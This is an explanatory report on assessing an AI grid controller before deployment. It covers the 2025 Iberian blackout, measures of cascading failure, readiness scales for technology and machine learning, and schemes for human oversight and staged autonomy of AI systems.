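Overvoltage relays disconnect a plant when the voltage gets high enough to damage its equipment. In Spain, these disconnections raised the voltage for other plants. Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so a plant that reduced its output or disconnected absorbed less or none, and its neighbours' voltage rose. The Granada plants were absorbing 165 megavars (the unit of reactive power) just before they disconnected. According to Albustami and Taha, the transmission voltage there was 417.9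 kilovolts, still within the usual European range of 380 to 420.

Spanish rules left little room for error because they allowed up to 435 kilovolts on the 400-kilovolt network, and some plants had to stay connected only up to that level. Some relays also had lower limits than the rules required, or acted instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten of the disconnections did not comply with the requirements.

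Albustami and Taha tested how much overvoltage relays contribute to this kind of cascade. On each of several test grids, they simulated the event predicted to cause the largest cascade. On three of the grids, it led to 11, 4 and 17 further disconnections. With the relays switched off, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage at which they would have disconnected, so most of the spread came from the disconnections themselves. When the plants instead adjusted their reactive power to the voltage, the disconnections fell to 2, 0 and 1. These results come from simulations, but they support the panel's account of how the collapse spread. Switching off relays on a real grid would expose equipment to damage.

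The last line of defence was also designed for a different problem, a fall in the grid's frequency when generation is lost. Automatic systems then cut off some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. They worked as designed, but cutting off customers also reduced the load on the lines, which, as Bialek explains, pushed the voltage even higher. This probably made little difference to the outcome, because overvoltage was already widespread.

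Faster voltage control could have stopped the cascade earlier. Operators had connected about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity by 12:32, but they switched reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommended automatic switching and wanted renewable plants to help control the voltage.

*Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, shows that Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds during this event. The official incident scale records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it recorded none in Spain. An operator who judged an AI controller by its count of recorded violations could miss a dangerous episode for the same reason.

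### Who was responsible, and whether AI was involved

The companies involved disagree about the causes. *The SO presents its report* (2025), from Spain's grid operator Red Eléctrica, blames power plants that disconnected too early or failed to absorb enough reactive power, and describes events that "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". EPRI's review, which two power companies paid for, highlights more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and Spain's long-standing trouble with high voltage. The panel found several interacting causes and did not assign liability. Bialek reports that the Spanish competition regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and power companies in April 2026.

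The panel's root-cause tree does not include AI, and there is no evidence that AI contributed. EPRI notes that the reports it reviewed do not document which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had, so they cannot show whether any of those tools used AI.

The blackout still provides evidence both for and against using an AI controller. The operators' procedure solved the problem it was written for but made another worse, and a controller trained to stop oscillations could do the same faster. But people were too slow to control the voltage in the final minute, which is an argument for automating that task, though conventional automatic equipment can do much of it without AI.

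### What λ leaves out

A λ estimated from line outages would have given little warning of the Iberian blackout, because the failures that drove it were mostly power plants disconnecting. Earlier large blackouts, such as the North American one of 2003, spread mainly through line outages. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) extends the model to cover line outages, disconnected customers and isolated parts of the grid together. It replaces λ with a table of rates at which each kind of failure leads to each of the others. An operator could in principle add plant disconnections, but would need enough records of each kind of failure.

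λ also changes with load. Ren and Dobson averaged it over nine years, so their figure mixes quiet nights with the most strained afternoons. An operator should care most about the strained hours, when the example controller would issue most of its instructions. Estimating λ for those hours alone means using fewer cascades, which makes the estimate less certain.

The grid Ren and Dobson studied had about 25 cascades a year, and an estimate from one year's data had a standard deviation of 0.14. If an operator of a similar grid compared the year before installing an AI controller with the year after, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.6 could easily be chance. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cascades.

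Missing data can matter even more. Ren and Dobson had to leave out an episode of about 260 outages in two days because the records did not give their times. The episode made up around two-fifths of all outages in the period, and including it might have changed the result considerably.

The model also does not represent the grid's physics or what dispatchers do during a cascade, although dispatchers' past actions affected the records. It can estimate how many lines will fail but not which ones, so it counts a line that supplies a city the same as any other. An estimate of λ made before the controller is installed describes a grid run by people, and λ may change as soon as the controller starts to act. The operator can use the earlier estimate as a baseline but has to test the controller's effect on λ separately.

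### Similar measures for markets and logistics

In financial markets, the closest equivalent to λ is the *branching ratio*. In models where each trade or price change makes others more likely, it is the average number of further events that each event triggers. As with λ, a value near 1 means that small disturbances can grow very large. *DebtRank* is a closer match for losses that spread between banks. It estimates how much of the total value in a financial network would be at risk if one institution got into trouble. Because it measures money instead of the number of failures, as λ does, it gives more weight to the loss of a large bank than to that of a small one.

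Transport planners use a *delay multiplier*, the total delay across a schedule divided by the original delay. If a lorry arrives an hour late and causes another 30 minutes of delay elsewhere, the multiplier is 1.5. It corresponds to the total 1/(1 − λ) in the branching model. For stock and purchasing, the *bullwhip ratio* compares the variability of a company's orders with the variability of its customers' demand. A ratio above 1 means the company's ordering amplifies small changes in demand and passes them to its suppliers. A buyer testing an AI purchasing system could measure the ratio before and after the system takes over.

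## Rating readiness, and what the scales leave out

The propagation rate describes the grid, but an operator also has to rate the AI system that would act on it. A vendor may state a *readiness level*, which is the system's step on a readiness scale.

### NASA's nine levels

NASA devised the best-known readiness scale, technology readiness levels, for space technology. GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*, a guide from the US government's audit office, notes that government agencies now commonly use the scale, sometimes with their own definitions. Levels 1 to 3 cover research, from observing a basic principle to showing in experiments that the critical function works. Levels 4 to 9 depend on where the technology has worked and how complete it was at the time. The table summarises the definitions in the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* and adds an equivalent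 for the example controller.

| Where it has worked | Level | What developers have shown | Equivalent for the example controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 4 | A component works in a laboratory | The model gives sound instructions on recorded grid data |
| Relevant environment | 5 and 6 | A component (5), then a prototype (6), works in realistic conditions | The model, then a prototype controller, copes with late and missing measurements on a detailed simulator |
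| Operational environment | 7 and 8 | A prototype (7), then the finished system (8), works in the real setting | A prototype, then the finished controller, works in trials on the operator's own grid |
| Proven in use | 9 | The finished system has done its real job | The controller has worked on that grid in normal service |

The evidence gets harder to produce at each level. In a 1995 NASA paper that the National Academies reprinted, a level 4 test of new aircraft control software might use simulated inputs in a laboratory. At level 5, engineers must combine the basic parts with reasonably realistic supporting equipment. A level 7 prototype must be at or near full scale and work well with neighbouring systems, according to definitions the National Academies took from NASA. At level 8, engineers must test every function in both simulated and operational scenarios.

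Test results are enough for level 8, but level 9 requires documented results from an actual mission (National Research Council, *Capabilities for the Future*, 2010). For software, NASA also expects thorough debugging and a support team in place (National Research Council, *A Constrained Space Exploration Technology Program*, 2008).

Suppose the example controller has run for two years on another company's distribution grid, and its vendor rates it at level 9. For the operator's transmission grid, the vendor has tested it only with a simulator, which supports level 6 at most. The vendor could honestly give either rating, so the operator has to ask where the controller reached the level quoted.

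In *Assessing Technology Readiness Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, rated each AI technology's readiness separately for each degree of *generality*, meaning the range of tasks and conditions it can handle. A technology can reach a high level for a narrow task and a much lower one for a broad task. The example controller would rate highly for one distribution grid and poorly for grids in general.

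### A version for machine learning

NASA's basic definitions suit hardware better than software. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a page from NASA's Earth science technology office, says that information systems need more precise categories. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version for software that learns from data.

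The readiness scale runs from 0 to 9. At levels 0 to 2, researchers develop an idea, try it on sample data and test it in a simulated setting. At level 3 they write sounder code, and at level 4 they show that the method works on real data from a possible application. At level 5 they hand the work over to product developers, who turn it into reliable software at level 6 and integrate it with existing systems at level 7. Level 8 is for final tests under expected conditions, and level 9 is for deployment and monitoring.

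Lavin and colleagues think most teams skip the middle of this sequence, levels 5 to 7. A team typically takes an existing model, adjusts it with its own data and deploys it. For a grid controller, engineers would probably discover at the skipped levels that its measurements arrive late or that it lacks data on relay settings.

Each level ends with a *gated review*, in which a panel either passes the technology or lists the work that remains. A research leader can approve level 0 alone, but level 8 needs a panel that represents everyone with a stake in the product. For the example controller, the panel should include dispatchers and the engineers who set the relays. Passing a review moves the technology to the next stage of development, but does not by itself give it permission to act.

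The team also keeps a *TRL card*, a running record of the technology's version, owners, data, assumptions and known weaknesses. Lavin and colleagues show one for a system that classifies brain tissue. It lists accuracy above 97% on five main types of brain cancer, but also states that the images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, that a human expert must take part, and that nobody has validated the system for other diseases. A similar card for the controller would list the grid conditions in which nobody has tested it, which would help the operator define an operating envelope.

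Ordinary readiness scales are designed for technologies that only move up. Lavin and colleagues add *switchbacks*, which return a component to an earlier level, where it must pass the reviews again. A team may use one when it discovers a technical gap or a review panel asks for more work. Others are automatic. After any change to a deployed system, the changed part must go back to level 7 or earlier.

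The project behind the brain-tissue system, for example, began at level 0 with research on the geometry of image data. At level 2 the team used synthetic images to show that the method could pick out unusual ones. Reviews at levels 3 to 5 led to two applications, examining brain tissue and finding defects in metal surfaces. The reviews also established that users would need a measure of the model's uncertainty.

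The team later passed the medical tool to a pharmaceutical company, which integrated it with its own software. The defect detector went into service, but the data differed between sites, which upset the balance between false alarms and missed defects. The team used a switchback from level 9 to level 4 to deal with such feedback, and added a check for the problem to its automated tests. Similar trouble is likely when a controller moves from one grid to another.

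Lavin and colleagues describe their framework as "a pilot's checklist, not autopilot". They report on projects that used it, but do not compare them with similar projects that did not use it. The case illustrates a useful procedure, but without that comparison we cannot tell how many failures the procedure prevents.

### When proven parts do not work together

The US Department of Defense began using NASA's scale in 1999. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) argues that the scale rates technologies separately and can miss problems in the links between them. Its example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost partly because two technologies, each evaluated on its own, used different units of measurement.

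Engineers therefore use a second scale, the *integration readiness level* (IRL), to rate each link between technologies from 1 to 9. At level 1, they have identified an interface. At level 2 the two technologies can influence each other, and at level 3 they can exchange data that both can interpret. Level 4 adds checks that the data arrives intact, level 5 adds control over the connection, and level 6 adds data translation, including unit conversion. At level 7 the link meets its requirements for performance and reliability. Level 8 requires a demonstration in the system's environment, and level 9 requires success in real operations.

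Sauser and colleagues combine the two scales into a *system readiness level* (SRL). They divide every rating by 9, so that the highest possible value is 1. For component *i*, the score is:

SRLᵢ = (1/nᵢ) × Σⱼ (IRLᵢⱼ × TRLⱼ)

The sum covers the component and every component linked to it, and nᵢ is the number of components in the sum. A component's link to itself counts as 1. The system's SRL is the average of all the component scores.

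In an illustrative example, an AI controller and a set of protective relays are both rated at technology level 9. The controller's voltage instructions affect what the relays measure, but it receives no data about their settings, so an assessor rates the link between them at 2 out of 9. Each component scores (1 + 2/9)/2, or 0.61, and so does the system. On the scale Sauser and colleagues propose, 0.60 to 0.79 means the system is still in development and demonstration.

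If the assessor then adds the control-room software, also at level 9 and fully integrated with the controller and the relays, those two each score (1 + 1 + 2/9)/3, or 0.74, and the software scores 1. The system's SRL rises to 0.83, which is in the range for production. Adding the grid's measurement network, equally mature and fully integrated with the other three, raises the SRL to 0.90, which is in the top range, for systems in operation, even though the controller still receives no data about the relay settings.

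### The objection to the arithmetic

Kujawski (2010) argued in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index* that this calculation is invalid. Readiness scales are *ordinal*, meaning that the numbers rank the levels but do not measure the distance between them. Level 6 does not represent twice as much readiness as level 3, and getting a sensor from level 5 to level 7 may take far less work than doing the same for a power system. Multiplying and averaging such numbers gives a precise result with no clear meaning.

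Kujawski also objected that strong components can make up for weak ones in the average, as they do in the example above. In one of his cases, adding a fully mature link raised a component's score from 0.59 to 0.73, although the component itself had not changed. The new score was higher than the component's technology rating, which was 0.67 on the same scale of 0 to 1.

Sauser and colleagues themselves warned against judging a system by a single number, and recommended looking at the component scores too. In their example of a 20-component naval system, one fully proven technology had two links at level 5. It scored 0.58, against 0.76 for the whole system, so its weakness was visible in the component scores. But a component score can still hide a bad link. In the four-part grid example, the controller scores 0.81, high enough for production, because its two good links outweigh the bad one.

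Kujawski instead proposes reporting the lowest technology rating and the lowest integration rating side by side. In the grid example these are 9 and 2, and adding more good components doesn't raise them. Lavin and colleagues similarly rate a system as only as ready as its least ready part. Using the lowest ratings is better for a tightly coupled grid, where one bad link can start a cascade, but the operator still can't tell from them how much harm that link could do. Kujawski also recommended a quantitative risk analysis, but it covers a project's performance, cost and schedule.

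### Idaho National Laboratory's tool for grid operators

Cognito, from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, brings harm into the assessment. Jones, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Cognito Framework Workbook*, divide the work into five steps:

1. Rate the organisation's own processes from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (optimised) and identify problems that AI might solve.
2. Match each problem to a use of AI in a catalogue, and note its consequence and technology maturity.
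3. Check the organisation's risk management, data, budget, staff, regulatory compliance and objectives.
4. Write a detailed plan, including what the AI will not do, and decide whether to build the system, buy it or work with a partner.
5. Choose safeguards such as manual override, monitoring and rules for approving changes.

An operator that only needs an initial decision can stop after the risk management part of step 3. The laboratory's web version, the *AI Readiness Framework Assessment Tool*, explains that steps 2 and 3 are separate because step 2 concerns the risk inherent in a use of AI, while step 3 concerns whether a particular organisation can manage that risk.

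The catalogue builds on work by Stewart, Yockey and colleagues in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025). It gives each use one of four consequence levels, from low to highest, based on what could happen if the AI failed or gave wrong outputs. It also gives each use a maturity rating: "ready now" for widely deployed products, "emerging" for pilots and early deployments, and "future state" for ideas without significant operational use. Load forecasting is rated moderate consequence and ready now, while autonomous real-time grid control is rated highest consequence and future state.

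The maturity ratings describe the industry in 2025 and may soon be out of date. The Xinchang dispatch agent was issuing commands on a county grid by June 2026, so "emerging" may now describe autonomous control on small distribution grids better. That would not change the rating for a transmission grid.

The choice of catalogue entry can also decide the result. The example controller most closely matches autonomous grid control, because it would change voltages across a transmission grid without a person's approval. But a vendor could argue that it does much the same job as software that dispatches solar panels, batteries and other small resources, since both adjust power output to relieve strain on the network. That software is high-consequence but ready now. An operator should choose the entry that matches the most harmful action the system could take.

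In step 3, the operator scores the possible harm from 0 to 5 in each of nine categories and adds up the scores. A total of 31 or more means high risk. Suppose a wrong instruction from the example controller could black out the region. An assessor might give 5 each for lost service, safety and reliability, 4 each for outage duration, cost and reputation, and 3 for equipment damage. Privacy and loss of critical data would each get 0. The total is 30, which is only medium risk.

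Kujawski's objection applies here too, because a low score for privacy offsets a high one for safety. This matters less in practice because Jones and colleagues require deeper analysis for medium-risk systems as well as high-risk ones. Even so, an operator should treat a 5 for safety or lost service as high risk, whatever the total.

Recent scales for AI agents mostly grade autonomy rather than readiness, and Cognito has no separate category for agents. One catalogue entry, "fully autonomous control systems", covers both language models that recommend actions to operators and systems that act without human oversight. An operator should rate the two kinds of system separately, because a dispatcher can reject a recommendation.

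Another Idaho National Laboratory scale, in *Artificial Intelligence in Energy Systems*, classifies grid software as traditional, emerging, hybrid or native. "Native" means that the vendor has built AI into the product's core. The scale is easy to mistake for a readiness rating, but it does not measure how well the AI works. The laboratory used AI tools to collect vendors' public claims and warns that it did not test the claims.

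### The example controller on each scale

The ratings below assume the controller has two years of service on another company's distribution grid, simulator tests for the operator's transmission grid, and no data on relay settings. The system readiness figures use the three-part version of the example.

| Scale | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NASA | 9 on the distribution grid, 6 on the transmission grid | Only simulator tests support its use on the transmission grid |
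| Joint Research Centre | High for one distribution grid, low for grids in general | It has worked in a narrow range of conditions |
| Lavin and colleagues | At level 7, with the review still to pass | Engineers have not finished integrating it |
| Integration readiness | 2 at the weakest link | It receives no data on relay settings |
| System readiness | 0.83 if the controller counts as level 9, 0.74 if level 6 | Well-integrated parts raise the average |
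| Cognito | Highest consequence, future state | It would control a transmission grid without approval for each action |

A vendor could truthfully quote "level 9" or "ready for production" from this table, while a sceptical dispatcher could quote "future state". The lower ratings are more useful to the operator because each one shows what work is missing. The NASA rating shows the need for trials on the transmission grid, and the integration rating shows the need for a supply of relay data. Cognito's rating is a reason to demand strong safeguards even after that work is complete.

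### What a high rating leaves out

Updates can make a rating obsolete. NASA's evidence for level 8 applies to a product "in its final configuration", but a vendor may retrain an AI model many times after deployment. Under the rule Lavin and colleagues propose, each new version would go back to level 7. If the vendor released one every month and integration tests took six weeks, the newest version would never be ready for use. The operator would have to accept fewer updates or test them faster.

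The grid can also change while the model stays the same. A power company might alter a relay setting without telling the controller's vendor. Lavin and colleagues require teams to monitor changes in the data a model receives, but a new relay setting may not affect that data until the relay disconnects something.

A system can operate for years and still have little experience of rare conditions. Level 9 requires successful operation but no minimum number of storms or equipment failures. At 200 instructions a day, the example controller would issue 146,000 in two years. If the grid were under severe strain for ten hours a year, and the controller issued 30 instructions an hour at those times, only 600 of its instructions would come during those hours. It could get half of those 600 wrong and still be 99.8% accurate overall.

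The scales also give little information about effects on other companies and their equipment. An assessor can rate only the links that someone has thought to list. The SRL formula makes this worse because it leaves out any pair of components with no planned connection. In the three-part example, an assessor who overlooked the link between the controller and the relays would give the system a perfect score of 1.00, compared with 0.83 from one who recognised the link and rated it poorly. An assessor could similarly overlook a link to a neighbouring grid, or to another company's trading program that responds to the controller's instructions.

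Cognito's risk analysis has a similar gap. Jones and colleagues ask operators to consider an AI system that is unavailable, inaccurate or slow. Those three cases leave out accidents in which the controller and the relays all work as designed, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander.

Finally, a readiness level applies to a technology, whereas an operator gives permission for particular actions. The example controller's redispatch and voltage instructions come from the same model and have the same readiness level. Dispatchers could reverse a wrong redispatch instruction in time, but not a wrong voltage instruction on a stressed part of the grid, so the same evidence may justify permitting the first but not the second. An operator might also reasonably let a less mature controller make a small, reversible change on a quiet night, if limits outside the model prevent it from doing more.

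### What the scales are good for

Readiness scales work best as minimum requirements, because a low rating can be enough to rule out live control but a high one only justifies further evaluation. For example, an operator might refuse to let the controller act unsupervised until it has reached NASA's level 8 on the operator's own grid and every link to protection equipment has reached integration level 7.

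They also give the buyer precise questions to ask. A vendor who claims level 9 should be able to say which version of the system reached that level, which grid it ran on, what equipment it was connected to and what conditions it operated under. The operator can record the answers on a card like the one Lavin and colleagues use, and recheck them whenever the model or the grid around it changes.

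## Choosing a stage of autonomy

Even a controller with high readiness ratings needs a rule about who decides what once it is in service. Proposals for staged autonomy set this rule by defining *autonomy levels*, a scale of which decisions a system may make without a person's approval. A complete proposal names the levels, gives people a role at each, and states what evidence justifies moving a system up a level, though several of the best-known schemes leave out the evidence.

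### From undersea equipment to cars

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the idea of stages of autonomy to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s for operating undersea equipment remotely. The scale runs from a person doing everything at the lowest level to the computer deciding and acting without consulting anyone at the highest.

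For a grid operator, the most important distinction on the scale is between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. If a busy dispatcher overlooked one of the example controller's instructions, the controller would send it at level 6 but not at level 5.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, later defined six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. At level 2, the driver must supervise constantly. At level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it signals. At level 4, the car needs no help from a driver within its permitted conditions. Regulators and carmakers widely use these levels, which describe how a car and a driver divide the work but do not set the tests a car must pass to move up.

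### EASA's three levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its levels in a concept paper of March 2024. The levels differ in who decides and who carries out the decision.

- **Level 1, assistance:** The AI system supports a person, who takes every decision and carries out every action. Level 1B includes help with choosing an action.
- **Level 2, teaming:** The system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it fully, can override it at any time and remains accountable.
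- **Level 3, advanced automation:** The system has full authority to decide and act. A person monitors it remotely at Level 3A, and nobody is involved at Level 3B.

EASA (2026) presented a newer description to aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It adds a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information without any link to a decision.

Whether EASA will accept a system depends on how serious its failure would be, as well as on its level. Aviation engineers rate software by this seriousness, with A as the most serious rating for aircraft components. In 2024 the agency said it would initially refuse AI in components rated A or B, because it had little experience with the technology. It also ruled out the common practice of lowering a component's rating when other parts of the design protect against its failure. So even a system that only gives advice could be too critical to approve.

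EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them (Levels 1 and 2). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that the agency had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to separate areas of aviation.

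In June 2026 EASA also released draft guidance that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning for the first time, according to its announcement. An operator who applied the scheme to the example controller would probably need both additions, and neither is final.

According to the agency's conference paper, an AI tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does need qualification if people rely on the output without that check. This principle applies well to grids. If dispatchers approve a controller's instructions without examining them, the controller needs the same evidence as one that acts alone.

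### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

1. As an *operator*, the user directs the work. The agent may suggest actions but carries out none without approval.
2. As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over any task.
3. As a *consultant*, the user gives advice while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent but may have no way to take direct control.
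4. As an *approver*, the user hears from the agent only when it needs permission in specified risky situations.
5. As an *observer*, the user can only monitor the agent.

They describe one agent doing the same research task at all five levels, with the same model and tools, to show that designers can choose an agent's autonomy whatever its capability. They also separate autonomy from *agency*, which depends on what an agent's tools let it do. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy. A grid operator could therefore give a controller more freedom over fewer actions.

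The scheme needs two adjustments for a control room. The collaborator and consultant roles suit a long project with a plan to discuss, whereas the example controller makes many short decisions. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI system, so an operator would have to specify that the approver must be a person. Otherwise, a vendor could meet the approval requirement with a second model that shares the first one's faults.

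### Four oversight modes for infrastructure

Sharma and Pursiainen wrote their scheme for critical infrastructure, and they say when to use each mode:

- **Human in the loop:** The system cannot proceed without a person's approval. They recommend this for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, where errors can do major harm.
- **Human on the loop:** The system acts, and a supervisor can interrupt or override it. They recommend this for steady operation and predictive maintenance.
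- **Full automation:** The system acts without routine human involvement, within preset safety limits. This is for routine work and for physical stabilisation that people are too slow to perform.
- **Human in command:** People set the goals, the safety limits and the conditions for escalating a problem. This is for crises and other situations that call for political or ethical judgement.

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" as crucial, the same line Sheridan and Verplank drew between levels 5 and 6. Human command is harder to place on a scale of autonomy, because people can set a system's goals and limits in any of the other modes. Sharma and Pursiainen accept this, and expect an infrastructure operator to run several modes at once or switch between them.

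### Where the example controller would fit

The table shows where four possible arrangements for the example controller fall on each scheme. It uses the same illustrative times as before. Dispatchers need eight minutes to reverse a wrong instruction, and they have 20 minutes to do so for redispatch but only 90 seconds for voltage on a stressed part of the grid.

| Arrangement | EASA | Feng and colleagues | Sharma and Pursiainen |
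|---|---|---|---|
| The controller recommends, and a dispatcher enters the instruction | Level 1B | Operator | Human in the loop |
| A dispatcher approves, and the controller sends the instruction | Level 2 | Operator | Human in the loop |
| The controller sends redispatch instructions, which dispatchers have time to reverse | Level 2 | Approver if it must ask about risky ones, otherwise observer | Human on the loop |
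| The controller sends urgent voltage instructions, which nobody has time to reverse | Level 3 | Observer | Full automation |

The vendor's proposal to let the controller send all its instructions directly combines the last two rows. A vendor might call the whole system Level 2 because dispatchers have an override button, but they can't press it in time to stop an instruction that does its harm in 90 seconds. An operator should therefore classify each type of action by whether a person can intervene in time.

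Level 2 of EASA's scheme also includes both a controller that waits for approval and one that acts first. A dispatcher would find these very different, so an operator using EASA's levels should record which applies.

The schemes would lead to different decisions. Feng and colleagues do not prescribe a level, but they consider the operator role well suited to expert work in which errors have serious consequences, which would limit the controller to giving advice. Under EASA's 2024 standard, an application that could black out a region would probably have been too critical to accept at any level. Sharma and Pursiainen would be the most permissive, probably allowing ordinary redispatch under supervision and urgent voltage control without it, provided that the design ensured safety.

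### Attaching evidence to each step

*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) includes a five-stage protocol for earning autonomy. The paper is about AI agents that analyse satellite images after disasters, where a wrong map can send rescuers to the wrong place. An agent would move up one stage at a time and move back down if it failed. The last column below adapts the stages to the example controller.

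| Stage | What the team measures | What the agent must show to move on | Equivalent for the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Accuracy over repeated runs, and whether the agent declines unanswerable tasks | Stable results and enough correct refusals | Simulated grid problems, some with essential readings missing |
| Replay | Agreement with maps that analysts delivered in past emergencies | Results within the service's normal quality limits | Recorded days of grid operation |
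| Shadow | Agreement with analysts during live events, with nothing released | Sustained agreement across types of event | *Shadow mode*, in which the controller runs on live data and engineers record its decisions without carrying them out |
| Supervised | How often quality checkers reject the output, and how much work corrections take | Few rejections over a set period | Dispatchers approve each instruction |
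| Conditional | Continuous monitoring for changes in performance | No further stage, and the service revokes permission if performance drifts | The controller acts alone on low-consequence instructions |

At the benchmark stage, Angelidis and colleagues want to measure the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all give the right answer, which is stricter than average accuracy. If *c* of *n* test runs are correct, they estimate this probability by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* correct ones by the number of ways to choose *k* runs from all *n*. For an agent that is right in nine runs out of ten, the estimate for five runs is 126/252, or one half. Its average accuracy would be 90%, which doesn't show how often the agent changes its answer.

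Even at the final stage, Angelidis and colleagues would let an agent act alone only on tasks whose errors do little harm and are easy to detect. Under that rule, the example controller could eventually make small redispatch changes by itself, but never issue urgent voltage instructions on a stressed grid, however good its record.

The CASE maturity model, which Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, designed for companies that run AI agents, attaches evidence to the organisation instead. It has five levels, each with an exit criterion:

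| Level | What the organisation must do to leave it |
|---|---|
| 0, ad hoc | Run one agent in production with feedback control and audited monitoring |
| 1, controlled | Document and monitor every path by which agents affect each other |
| 2, emergence-aware | Show that every supervising team can handle the range of behaviour its agents produce at peak times |
| 3, requisite | Raise and lower autonomy across all agents according to live error budgets |
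| 4, autonomic | No higher level, but the organisation must keep operating successfully and renew its certification after changes |

The level 2 criterion gives operators a way to calculate whether human oversight is adequate. Telukunta and colleagues require the variety of situations that people can handle, multiplied by the help they get from filtering and other tools, to be at least as great as the variety of behaviour the agents produce. Variety is hard to measure, but operators can use workload as a crude test. For example, suppose the controller sent 30 instructions an hour under strain and a dispatcher took four minutes to check each one. The dispatcher could check only 15 an hour, so the operator would need more staff, better tools or fewer instructions.

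The *error budget* in the level 3 criterion is the amount of failure an organisation will tolerate over a period. A controller that used up its budget would lose some of its autonomy. A single budget would be dangerous on a grid, because a wasteful redispatch and a near-blackout could each count as one error. Telukunta and colleagues suggest tracking the budget separately for each class of violation, which would avoid this.

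They also offer a compromise on whether to average readiness scores. An assessor scores four areas from 0 to 1: individual agents, interactions between agents, human supervision and operations. The overall score is 0.6 times the lowest score plus 0.4 times the average. An organisation that scores 0.25 in three areas and 0 in the fourth gets 0.075, well below the 0.25 it needs for level 1.

### What organisations have tried

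Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 enterprise deployments of AI agents and placed all of them at level 0. None showed any evidence of monitoring how agents affect each other, and 28 had exactly the scores in the example above. The scores probably understate what the companies do, because they came from public case studies and similar material, and counted anything a company did not mention as absent. The exercise also tested the model only as a way to measure deployments. Telukunta and colleagues draw on their own experience of running agents in large companies, but they leave independent trials to future work, and nobody has shown that organisations at higher levels have fewer accidents.

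No agent has passed even the first gate in *Trust Before Autonomy*, partly because none of the twelve sets of benchmark tests that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed reports both measures the gate requires. They also found no published replay or shadow-mode study of such an agent. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) describe four stages, from assistance to "governed autonomy", and would base promotion on demonstrated reliability. They illustrate the stages with an agent that answers customers' emails, but say the example is neither a real deployment nor an empirical test. Sharma and Pursiainen report no trial of their oversight modes.

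Aviation has gone further, mainly at the lowest level. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first uses were likely to be warnings that a plane may overrun the runway, followed by detection of other traffic. Both inform a pilot, who still flies the plane. The driving levels have the longest record of use, but a car can usually slow down and stop when its automation fails, and a grid has no equivalent. An operator can reasonably borrow the structure of these schemes, but has to justify each move to a higher level with evidence from its own grid.

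### The security agencies' position

Government security agencies want tighter limits than most of these schemes would impose. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries issued joint guidance on AI in *operational technology*, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. They warned against letting large language models make safety decisions in these systems. Guidance on AI agents from May 2026 advised organisations to limit the agents to low-risk tasks and deploy them incrementally.

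Sharma and Pursiainen's case for full automation conflicts with this less than it seems to, once an operator considers what kind of system is involved. One of their examples, balancing load within milliseconds, does not require a language model, which would usually be too slow anyway. The warning about language models also does not directly cover the example controller, because it is a narrow learned controller. The warning would apply if the vendor added a language model that read alarms and chose which instructions to send.

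A conflict remains over decisions that people have too little time to make and existing automatic equipment handles badly. The voltage instruction with a 90-second limit may be one of them. Requiring a dispatcher's approval would satisfy a cautious reading of the agencies' advice, but the approval could come after the damage, just as manual switching was too slow in the Iberian blackout.

Even so, before giving a learned controller this kind of task, an operator should find out whether simpler automation could do it, or whether running the grid with more slack would give people enough time to do it themselves.

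### Three objections to staged autonomy

**A single autonomy scale hides differences between tasks.** A controller may be excellent at spotting overloads but poor at choosing how to relieve them, so one level for the whole system will be too high for some of its work or too low for the rest. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) notes that Parasuraman and colleagues extended Sheridan and Verplank's scale across four types of function: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level for each. Sharma and Pursiainen's combination of modes has a similar effect.

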